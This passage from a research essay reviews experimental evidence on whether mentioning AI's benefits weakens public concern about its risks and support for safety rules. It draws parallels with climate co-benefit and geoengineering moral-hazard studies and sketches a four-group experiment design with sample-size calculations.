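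*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explained this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it, instead of weighing them separately. Someone who feels better about AI after reading that it may cure cancer would then also judge it less dangerous, even though finding a cure would not show that anyone can control the system.

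If people use such a shortcut, they should rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. The groups were too small for the correlations on single items to be very reliable, but the correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Many people see messages about AI in a headline or a short clip, which gives them about as little time to think as the hurried students had.

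The second experiment bears more directly on dilution, because the researchers changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and for benefit on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. The researchers randomly assigned each student one type of text, describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. No text covered both benefits and risks.

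Ratings of risk and benefit tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.75 across the twelve combinations of text and technology. Among individual students, a text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the same way in 23%. So despite the average effect, many students did not treat good news about benefits as good news about safety.

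One of the texts resembles the trust version of the precondition argument. It attributed nuclear power's good safety record partly to an industry "heavily monitored and regulated by the federal government", with federal regulators at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.5 to 6.6 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not mention benefits. Hearing that officials supervise a technology may therefore lead people to see it as more useful. But the text also mentioned the plants' design and said that the Three Mile Island accident had harmed nobody's health, so those details, rather than the regulation, may have changed the ratings.

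It also described rules that were already in force. An advocate for new AI rules has to say that supervision is missing, which by the same reasoning should make AI look both riskier and less useful.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people, half of them from an American online panel and half from a British one. They used the same texts and found the expected pattern in three of the four conditions:

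| What people read | Change in the other rating, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Judged risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Judged risk hardly changed (down 0.14) |
| The risks are high | Judged benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Judged benefit rose by 0.74 |

The 0.62 effect in the first row would worry an advocate. It is about 7% of the scale's length, and it came from a text that did not mention risk. The third row shows a larger effect, 1.01, in the other direction, because people who read about risks became more doubtful about the benefits. If both effects occur within one message, the warning may reduce belief in the benefits more than the promise of benefits reduces concern about the risks. That would be a particular problem for the precondition argument, which gives people a reason to support rules only if they want the benefits. But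 the texts were not equally strong, so the difference between the two effects may come from the writing.

Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect, as Efendic and colleagues point out. People may have reached the same answer by reasoning. Someone who reads that nuclear plants supply much of the country's electricity might infer that the plants cannot be very dangerous, because otherwise the government would have closed them.

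The two explanations predict different results for a paired message. If people infer that a useful product on sale must be reasonably safe, an advocate can block the inference by saying that no one is required to check an AI system before its release. If talk of benefits instead lowers concern by making people feel good about AI, that statement would work only by making them feel less good about it.

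Mood may matter, but the evidence is weak. In the American half of the sample, the link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger among people who reported a more pleasant mood. An advocate who opens with an uplifting picture of the future might therefore weaken concern about the risks even more. But Efendic and colleagues measured people's moods without trying to change them, and few participants were in a bad mood.

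In the British sample, the researchers also gave another 192 people a paired message, with information about both the risks and the benefits of each technology. They left this group out of the analysis because a text that covers both cannot show how people's rating of one affects their rating of the other. That was sensible for a replication, but this group was the most relevant to the question of dilution. The researchers posted their data sets online, so someone else may be able to work out how the group responded.

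### AI experiments that show people one side

Several researchers have randomly assigned people to read different messages about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read a "social progress" message supported AI more than those who read one comparing it to Pandora's box. Adding pictures, including some of menacing film robots, made no difference. The result shows that messages can affect support for AI, but the Pandora's box message could have lowered support while the social progress message had no effect. To measure the effect of the social progress message, researchers have to compare people who read it with people who read no message.

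Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, made that comparison with 2,142 Americans. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could reduce the energy use and carbon emissions of American buildings, and two read that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. Within each pair, one text cited scientists and the other cited a news report, but the choice of source made almost no difference to the results.

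The texts strongly affected beliefs about the subject they covered. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, which is slightly positive. The benefit texts raised the average by 20.5 points, and the risk texts lowered it by 29.4.

Support for regulation moved much less. Participants rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, again from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged 41.7. The benefit texts lowered support by 4.2 points and the risk texts raised it by 5.4. The 4.2-point fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even on the more lenient one-sided test Brodeur and colleagues had planned, although their abstract says that positive messages led to lower support for regulation. The data fit anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. The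 gap of nearly 10 points between benefit readers and risk readers was clear.

A third result may matter more to advocates who worry about catastrophe. The benefit texts, which were about the energy use of buildings, did not significantly change people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity (up 1.8 points), their own lives or their work. The risk texts made people 10.5 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity. In this experiment, then, the risk texts changed opinions on other subjects, while the benefit texts mostly did not, though they did make readers more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Texts that promised broader benefits might have wider effects.

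The benefit texts also contained a claim with the same form as the precondition argument. According to them, AI alone might cut buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050, but by 40% in combination with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Most of the promised benefit depended on policy. Reading this did not make people keener to regulate AI companies, and may have made them less keen. The policies promote efficient buildings rather than restrain AI, so people had no reason to connect them with rules for developers. An advocate who says that AI's benefits need "the right policies" may have the same problem unless they name the rules.

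### Headlines and catastrophic risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a larger set of risks. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most American and the rest British, one group read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

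The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People remained more convinced that AI would cause present harms than that it would cause a catastrophe.

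That result is mildly reassuring about messages that cover several subjects, because raising one concern did not reliably reduce another. But both subjects were risks. If a general feeling about AI drives people's judgments, hearing about one risk should make another seem worse, and the first experiment found a small effect of that kind. A benefit evokes the opposite feeling, so the result cannot rule out that mentioning benefits dilutes concern about risks.

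The benefit headlines could have been used to test directly how good news affects fear of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi chart every group's ratings but don't estimate the headlines' effect, since they were answering a different question. They have published the data, so the effect could still be estimated. The third experiment had 4,800 participants, or about 1,200 per group if the groups were equal, which is enough to detect a fairly small effect. The second experiment also asked about support for governing AI, so the effect on that support could be checked too.

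Another experiment, reported in Mitts and Raviv's *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024), varied both the message and the speaker. It was part of a representative American survey and covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The abstract describes the design but not the results. Both companies and critics make the precondition argument, so it would be useful to know whether a hopeful message weakens concern more when it comes from a company than when it comes from a critic.

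### Why one-sided messages cannot settle the question

Testing a benefit-only message measures the effect of hearing good news compared with hearing nothing. An advocate who pairs benefits with a warning needs to know the effect of adding good news to that warning. The two effects may not be the same.

Suppose the effects of the two halves simply add up. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the warning raised support for regulation by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, and the text about benefits lowered it by 4.2. Someone who read both would then support regulation 1.2 points more than someone who read nothing, so the benefits would cancel most of the warning's effect.

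The effects of mentioning risks and benefits might also interact. A reader who has just learned that AI threatens jobs may distrust the promised benefits, which would then have less effect than they have alone. Or the benefits may give people a reason to care about rules. A patient who hopes for an AI-designed drug has more to lose from a disaster that stops the research than someone who expects nothing from AI. In that case, mentioning the benefits alongside the risks could raise support for rules, even if mentioning the benefits alone lowers it.

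Stone's British recordings don't test this, because every participant heard all five. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed 1,035 Americans tweets about AI image generators. Some participants saw tweets that presented the images as real art, others saw tweets that expressed artists' concerns or outrage, and one group saw competing interpretations. But seeing several people argue on Twitter is different from hearing one speaker admit both sides and then ask for rules. The experiment also had at least four groups, which averaged at most about 260 people each, so it could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more on a typical 100-point scale.

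### An experiment with a balanced message

Battiston and colleagues provide the best evidence on mixed messages, because they used large samples and measured both the concerns people raised and the action they wanted. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read no statement. The rest each read one of three statements that a politician might make, with roughly 2,700 people per statement.

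The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain, mentioned both sets of effects, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers from it. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so they were more attentive than most voters are to a politician.

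They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation and gave two arguments for their answer, which a language model sorted by theme. Later they could choose to support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition, or none. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading no statement:

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
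|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses in the arguments | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The balanced statement increased demand for political intervention, but by less than the pessimistic statement did. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. That share was 4 points higher among people who read the balanced statement, about 60% of the increase produced by the pessimistic statement. The balanced statement also produced less than half the pessimistic statement's increase in mentions of job losses.

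Given the group sizes, the margin of error on each of those comparisons is roughly 2.5 points. The 6.6-point gap in mentions of job losses is far larger, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.7-point gap in demand for intervention only just exceeds the margin.

The gap in mentions of job losses appeared in all three countries. In Germany, the pessimistic statement raised such mentions by 7 points and the balanced one by less than 1. The increase in demand for intervention is less dependable, because it came mostly from Italy, where the balanced statement raised demand by 8.5 points. The increases in the United States (2.8 points) and Germany (0.3 points) were not statistically significant.

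The effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements on demand for intervention seem to have simply added up when the two were combined. Their separate effects, −2.6 and +6.7, sum to +4.1, and the balanced statement produced +4.0. For mentions of job losses, the separate effects sum to +9.2, but the balanced statement produced only +5.5. On that measure, mentioning the benefits seems to have weakened the warning even more than one would expect from the optimistic statement's effect alone.

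A simpler explanation for part of this is that the balanced statement gave a weaker warning. The pessimistic politician said that AI *will* lead to a worse future, while the balanced one said that it will *potentially* lead to job losses. That difference could have led to less concern even without the good news. The promises differed as well. The balanced politician offered to promote AI, which may have made protection seem less urgent.

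The concern was also about jobs rather than safety, and "intervene" could mean subsidising AI as well as restraining it. Battiston and colleagues counted how many people brought up job losses when explaining their answer, rather than asking directly how worried they were about jobs in general. Someone may stay just as worried while mentioning something else. When people were asked how likely they were to lose their own job to technology, the statements made no significant difference to their answers.

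The statement also did not include the precondition argument. The balanced politician offered to promote AI "on one hand" and protect workers "on the other hand", which suggests that the two aims conflict. A politician who said that protecting workers is how the country will get AI's benefits might do better or worse.

### Less concern, but more support for rules?

A paired message can lower concern and still raise support for rules only if people want the rules for reasons other than fear, such as getting AI into hospitals sooner. Advocates of the precondition argument are in effect relying on such reasons.

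One set of results from Battiston and colleagues fits this possibility. They also let people choose from nine policies and combined two of them, stronger regulation of AI and social media and the breaking up of large technology companies, into a single measure of support for constraints. Among the 95% of participants who said they had paid attention, the balanced statement raised support for these constraints by 4.8 points and the pessimistic one by 2.5, even though the balanced statement produced fewer mentions of job losses.

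The gap is probably larger than chance alone would usually produce, but it is one of many comparisons in the study. Battiston and colleagues describe the three statements as having similar effects on support for regulation. Even the optimistic statement raised support for these constraints by 2.4 points, so part of the increase may come from reading any politician's speech about AI before answering. Neither policy is specifically about safety. The gap is a reason to run a proper test, but it is too weak as evidence for an advocate to rely on.

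However, the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points, from 45% among people who read no statement, mainly by lowering support for the optimistic petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect. People who had read both sides were thus less likely to offer to act themselves, although they were more likely to want politicians to act. A campaign that needs people to write letters or attend meetings may lose more from a balanced message than one would expect from a poll on regulation.

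That loss of energy would make sense if anger and fear lead people to act. In a later survey of 2,991 of the same participants, people associated the balanced petition more with happiness, and less with anger and fear, than the other two. Yet of the roughly 3% of the sample who went on to sign a petition on Change.org, 52% signed the balanced one, compared with 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. A balanced petition may therefore attract more signatures than a pessimistic one, even if a balanced statement inspires fewer people to sign anything. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read.

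The effects also depended on people's prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention and mentions of job losses only among people who had started out pessimistic. The balanced and pessimistic statements raised mentions of job losses mostly among optimists. When a message pairs benefits with a warning, the warning may therefore be new to technology enthusiasts, who may have little concern to dilute. Alarmed audiences have more concern to lose and already hear plenty of warnings, so the benefits may affect their answers more than the warning does. This is another reason to use the precondition argument mainly with enthusiasts.

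These effects may not last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed people again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention or for any policy. Events in between, including an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government, may have contributed, but a single short statement is unlikely to change opinions permanently anyway. Dilution would therefore matter most to a campaign that repeats the same paired message for months, and nobody has tested the effect of such a campaign.

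### A test with four groups

Researchers could measure dilution properly with an experiment in which people read about AI's benefits, its risks, both or neither. All four texts would end with the same call for rules. The group that reads about neither would first read an unrelated passage, to keep the texts similar in length. The passage on risks must be worded identically wherever it appears, or the effect of a weaker warning could again look like dilution.

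Afterwards everyone would rate their concern about AI's risks and their support for the rules, each from 0 to 100. Suppose these made-up averages came back:

| Text | Concern about risks | Support for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 60 |
| Benefits | 46 | 58 |
| Risks | 60 | 66 |
| Both | 56 | 69 |

In the last two rows, adding the benefits to the warning lowered concern by 4 points (from 60 to 56) but raised support for rules by 3 points (from 66 to 69). An advocate who wants a law passed would choose the paired message, but one who wants people to take catastrophe seriously, whatever they think of a particular bill, might mention only the risks.

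In the first two rows, where the texts contain no warning, mentioning the benefits lowered concern by the same 4 points but also lowered support for rules by 2. A researcher who had tested only these two texts would have wrongly told the advocate to leave the benefits out.

Mentioning the benefits raised support by 3 points when the message included the warning and lowered it by 2 points when it didn't. The 5-point difference between these effects is called an interaction. Earlier experiments with benefit-only messages are a good guide to messages that pair benefits with a warning if the interaction is close to zero, but not if it is large.

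The number of people needed depends on how much individual answers vary. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, answers on regulation had a standard deviation of about 25 points after conversion to a 100-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% level of significance, the formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

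Detecting a difference of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 25, would take about 1,090 people per group. Brodeur and colleagues had planned for at least 394 per group, enough to detect a difference of 5 points. Groups of that size would give a researcher only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 3.

Detecting an interaction of 3 points requires about 2,180 people per group, or 8,720 across four groups. That is twice as many per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups, because the calculation uses four averages instead of two and each adds error. A researcher who cares only about dilution could compare just the risk text and the paired text, which would require 2,180 people in all.

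Even if the difference were exactly zero, the researcher could rule out a large dilution but not a small one, because with 1,090 people per group the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points. Asking people for their views before they read anything, and adjusting for those answers, would roughly halve the number of people needed if answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7. But people may be reluctant to change an opinion they stated a few minutes earlier.

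Two more groups would connect the experiment to the precondition argument. One would read the paired text plus a sentence saying that the benefits depend on the rules, and the other would read nothing. With 1,090 people in each of these two groups and 2,180 in each of the other four, the experiment would need 10,900 people, slightly fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

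## What has research on climate messages and two-sided arguments found?

Nobody seems to have run that six-group experiment, but researchers have spent decades testing similar messages on other subjects. Most of the closest studies are about climate change, where advocates also wonder whether to talk about danger or a better future.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. Refutational two-sided messages try to show that the opposing argument is wrong or irrelevant. Nonrefutational ones mention the opposing argument without responding to it, or say only that other considerations outweigh it.

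A 1991 meta-analysis by the communication scholar Mike Allen found that refutational messages persuaded people more than one-sided messages did, while nonrefutational messages persuaded them less. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 different messages, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the wording of one text.

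Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* reports that it favored two-sided arguments, with a major proviso about how the speaker handles the opposing view. On subjects other than advertising, O'Keefe found that two-sided messages that refuted the opposing view were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, while those that mentioned the opposing view without refuting it were less persuasive and no more credible. A speaker who concedes a point to seem fair may therefore lose some support without gaining trust.

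People who campaign for AI safety rules face the objection that AI will bring great benefits and that rules will delay them. They could respond in at least three ways, as in these made-up messages:

- *AI systems can fail dangerously, so developers should have to pass safety tests.*
- *AI will help find new medicines. But AI systems can fail dangerously, so developers should have to pass safety tests.*
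- *Some people say safety tests will keep new medicines from patients. In fact, hospitals will not use a system that nobody has checked, so tests will get the medicines to patients sooner.*

The message that only warns is one-sided. The one that adds new medicines mentions the benefits but doesn't answer the objection, while the one about hospitals does. "AI has great benefits, and rules secure them" falls between those two, because it contradicts the objection without giving a reason. To refute the objection, it would have to explain how rules secure the benefits.

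The control and trust versions of the precondition argument can provide that explanation. The survival version is harder to classify, since people who make it admit that rules cause delay but dispute that AI would deliver its benefits without them.

The balanced statement that Battiston and colleagues tested was nonrefutational, since the politician never explained how promoting AI was compatible with protecting workers. Consistent with the meta-analyses, it raised demand for intervention less than the pessimistic statement did. A version that answered the objection might have done better.

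Whether an advocate mentions the other side will probably make little difference, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness and Can't Be Counted On*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including this one. For a typical choice, the average difference was a correlation of about 0.10, which is about 5 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Results also varied so much between studies that the option that is better on average can easily be worse in a particular case.

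These studies mostly measured whether people accepted a message's conclusion, which for AI would be support for rules, so they offer no evidence about dilution.

### Climate policy as a source of growth and better health

Climate advocates have long hoped to win support by talking about issues other than climate. In 2009, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet wrote that connecting climate change to a broader coalition's concerns could "generate the level of public engagement required for policy action" (quoted in McCright and colleagues, 2016). Researchers call the other gains from climate policy, such as new jobs or cleaner air, its co-benefits.

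The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2012). The researchers first surveyed 155 people who denied that humans were changing the climate. Those who thought climate action would make society more caring or speed up economic and technological development intended to do more for the environment.

Bain and colleagues then ran an experiment with 347 people. According to Climate Code Red (2014), participants read personal testimonials, some describing a more caring or more developed society and another describing avoiding environmental destruction, with lines such as "We'd be less affected by food and water shortages". Among sceptics, the testimonials about society produced stronger intentions to act than the one about environmental destruction. Among people who already accepted climate change, the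 difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The experiment divided 347 people among three kinds of message and then compared sceptics with believers, so each group of sceptics was far too small to give a precise estimate. It also compared co-benefits with a risk message instead of adding co-benefits to a risk message.

*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), by Paul Bain and colleagues, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who expected climate action to bring development or a more caring community were more willing to act, even after the researchers accounted for how important each person thought climate change was. But the survey only measured expectations, so it can't show that the expectations made people more willing to act. People who favor climate action for other reasons may also expect good things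 from it.

Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested the idea in two experiments with 1,675 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read texts that justified climate policy by the climate risks it would reduce, its economic gains, its benefits to communities or its benefits to health. Parts of the experiments closely followed Bain's wording and measures, but Bernauer and McGrath also asked directly about support for policies.

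Changing the reason given for climate policy did not reliably change people's support for it, their intentions or their willingness to act as environmental citizens. Sceptics did not respond better to co-benefits. In one experiment, the estimated effects on policy support were fairly large and negative among people who did not consider climate change serious, but they were not statistically significant.

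Bernauer and McGrath accept that they could have missed a real effect, or that other wording might work. But they think reframing fails for general reasons. People have heard many arguments about climate policy before they enter an experiment, and their views depend heavily on ideology, income and social norms, which a paragraph of text cannot change.

Larger tests have found small effects. Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested ten of the most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans, and six of them changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared eleven short exercises and texts among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, but only by about 2.6%. Alarming information was the most effective at getting people to share a climate message, but none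 of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Most of these interventions were not about co-benefits, so they are relevant here mainly because they show how little any brief message is likely to achieve.

The choice of co-benefit may also matter. Severson and Coleman found that arguments about economic fairness raised overall support for climate policy, while arguments about economic efficiency did not. Similarly, in the British and Californian message tests on AI, promises of growth were less persuasive than messages about who pays and who profits.

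An opposing message can outweigh a positive one. McCright and colleagues tested four popular ways to justify climate action, including economic opportunity and public health, and also showed some people a message denying climate change. The positive messages had little or no effect on beliefs, but the denial message reduced both belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Advocates for AI rules will usually face opposition too.

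### Why AI might be different

Climate change divides Americans by party much more than AI does. Zhou (2016) describes gaps of around 40 percentage points in opinion on climate, while the parties were only nine points apart in the Gallup poll on AI safety and speed. Zhou thinks polarisation is the likely reason researchers have found it hard to shift opinion on climate by framing. Bernauer and McGrath expected framing to work better on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it, and many people fit that description on AI regulation. A message about AI may therefore change more minds than a similar message about climate.

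The precondition argument also has a disadvantage, because AI's benefits come from the technology that safety rules restrain. Closing a coal power station both cuts emissions and cleans the air, so even someone who doesn't care about climate has a reason to support it. But someone who learns that AI may cure cancer has no reason to support safety tests unless they also believe the tests will bring the cure sooner or keep it from being lost.

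Bain's results only weakly support a message about AI's benefits, because the climate sceptics he studied only had to believe that climate action would produce a better society, while people who hear the precondition argument have to accept an additional step. The closest equivalent to a climate co-benefit would be something the rule itself produces, such as better protection against hackers from an AI security law.

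Bernauer and McGrath also report a side result that is more encouraging for advocates who mainly want to pass laws. A considerable share of the people who did not think climate change was serious still supported government action against it, although they were overwhelmingly unwilling to become active themselves. If AI is similar, a message that reduces concern may reduce volunteering more than it reduces support for legislation.

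Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument. Time and public attention are limited, so a campaign that gives more to jobs and health has less for climate risk. Bernauer has also recommended a mix of arguments in which information about the risks is as important as the rest. The same limits would apply to a thirty-second message about AI.

### Does a technical remedy make people want fewer emission cuts?

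The closest climate parallel to dilution comes from experiments on technical remedies. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, while solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Many scientists have worried that people who hear of such remedies will see less need to cut emissions, a danger they call moral hazard. Hearing of them could also have the opposite effect, because people may conclude that the climate must be in serious trouble if scientists are considering reflecting sunlight away from the planet.

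In a survey of 984 American adults, Kimberly Wolske and colleagues found some moral hazard from carbon removal. People who read about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat, which was linked to weaker support for emission cuts. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect, and it directly increased conservatives' support for emission cuts.

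For some of the technologies, the same text also increased support in other ways, which partly offset the loss. Advocates of a paired message about AI hope for this combination of lower concern and little loss of support. However, the researchers randomly assigned what people read, not how threatened they felt, so the link between feeling less threatened and supporting fewer cuts is only a correlation.

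In April 2024, another experiment on 2,509 Americans used a design very close to the one needed to measure dilution. Everyone first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. One group then read that cutting emissions was essential, another read about solar geoengineering and its risks, a third read both texts, and a fourth read neither. Average support for eight climate policies hardly differed between the groups. People who read both texts supported the policies 0.053 standard deviations more than people who read neither, which was not a statistically significant difference. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, it would be about 1.3 points.

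People also did not become complacent after reading about geoengineering. They were 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts. Those who read about geoengineering without the message on cutting emissions also became more worried about climate change.

Differences in tone probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. The 2024 text mentioned harmful side effects. In an earlier experiment, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that support for emission cuts fell when a very optimistic description of geoengineering suggested that people would not need to do much else, but not when the description was more moderate. Some of the same researchers later tested descriptions of carbon removal with and without information about the damage from climate change. The results were mixed, according to *U-M study finds discussing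 carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*, from CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan.

Some researchers have hoped that hearing about a remedy would make sceptics take the problem more seriously. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that reading about geoengineering reduced the divide over whether climate science was valid. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, argues that the experiment did not show this because its premise was wrong, and Raimi and colleagues did not find that learning about geoengineering made conservatives less sceptical. This weakens the hope that technology enthusiasts will take AI's dangers more seriously once they hear that safety and progress go together.

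### What people do after they hear about a remedy

People's opinions may not match their actions, so several experiments have measured what people do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave a representative sample of 2,284 Americans the chance to donate to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on either. In an earlier experiment with about 650 Germans, Christine Merk and colleagues found that such information made people willing to pay more to offset their emissions. Cherry and colleagues used a group game with real stakes to test whether people cut emissions more or less when they expect another player to use geoengineering. The prospect of geoengineering also increased efforts to cut emissions in this experiment.

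Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* was by far the largest test, with about 340,000 Facebook users. They placed advertisements for a large American environmental charity and counted how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first part of the test, describing solar geoengineering as part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy did not significantly change the number of likes.

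The newsletter results look much less reassuring than the paper's title. One advertisement asked people to help the charity cut emissions. Others added carbon removal or solar geoengineering, either as a distraction from cutting emissions or as a substitute for it. About 91,000 people saw one of them:

| Advertisement | Liberals who signed up | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
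| Carbon removal as a distraction | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal as a substitute | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering as a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering as a substitute | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Among liberals, mentioning a remedy reduced sign-ups by 36% to 57%. Sign-ups fell by a similar amount among moderates, while the smaller differences among conservatives were not statistically significant. Even telling people not to be distracted by the remedy did not prevent the drop.

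That does not prove that people cared less about emissions. The advertisement without a remedy was also the shortest and simplest. The versions that presented a remedy as a substitute asked people to support research into it, so a low sign-up rate could mean they preferred emission cuts. Facebook's software also affects who sees each advertisement, so the groups may have differed. When Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask for likes, the losses mostly disappeared, and the warning against being distracted by solar geoengineering raised likes among moderates from 2.55% to 3.56%.

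Still, Battiston and colleagues found a similar split for AI. Their balanced statement raised demand for political action but lowered willingness to sign a petition. A campaign that needs sign-ups should therefore count sign-ups when it tests a message, and keep its advertisements short.

People may also overestimate how much others will reduce their efforts. In experimental games, Talbot Andrews and colleagues found that people who made policy decisions expected others to do less about climate change once geoengineering was available, but the other participants showed no sign of doing less. An advocate who never mentions AI's benefits, for fear of making people less concerned about safety, could be making the same mistake.

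### How far the parallel goes

People who hear about carbon removal have a good reason to worry less about climate change, because carbon removal would reduce the danger. A cancer drug designed by AI wouldn't make AI any less dangerous, so if hearing about the drug lowers concern about AI, the cause must be something less direct, such as the affect heuristic. Dilution from such benefits could therefore be weaker than moral hazard from carbon removal.

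Solar geoengineering also frightens people in a way that most of AI's promised benefits do not. Much of the extra worry in the 2024 experiment probably came from the idea of spraying chemicals into the sky, so advocates can't count on news of AI's benefits to raise concern in the same way.

Some claims about AI are much closer to claims about carbon removal. Daniel Castro, for example, argues that more capable AI will help researchers find vulnerabilities and test safeguards, which presents AI as a remedy for its own risks. People who believe this have a direct reason to worry less and to see less need for rules. Judging by Raimi's results, the danger is greatest when a message suggests that the remedy makes other measures unnecessary. An advocate could cite AI's benefits to medicine or public services rather than to safety research, or say that AI's help with safety does not replace independent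 tests.
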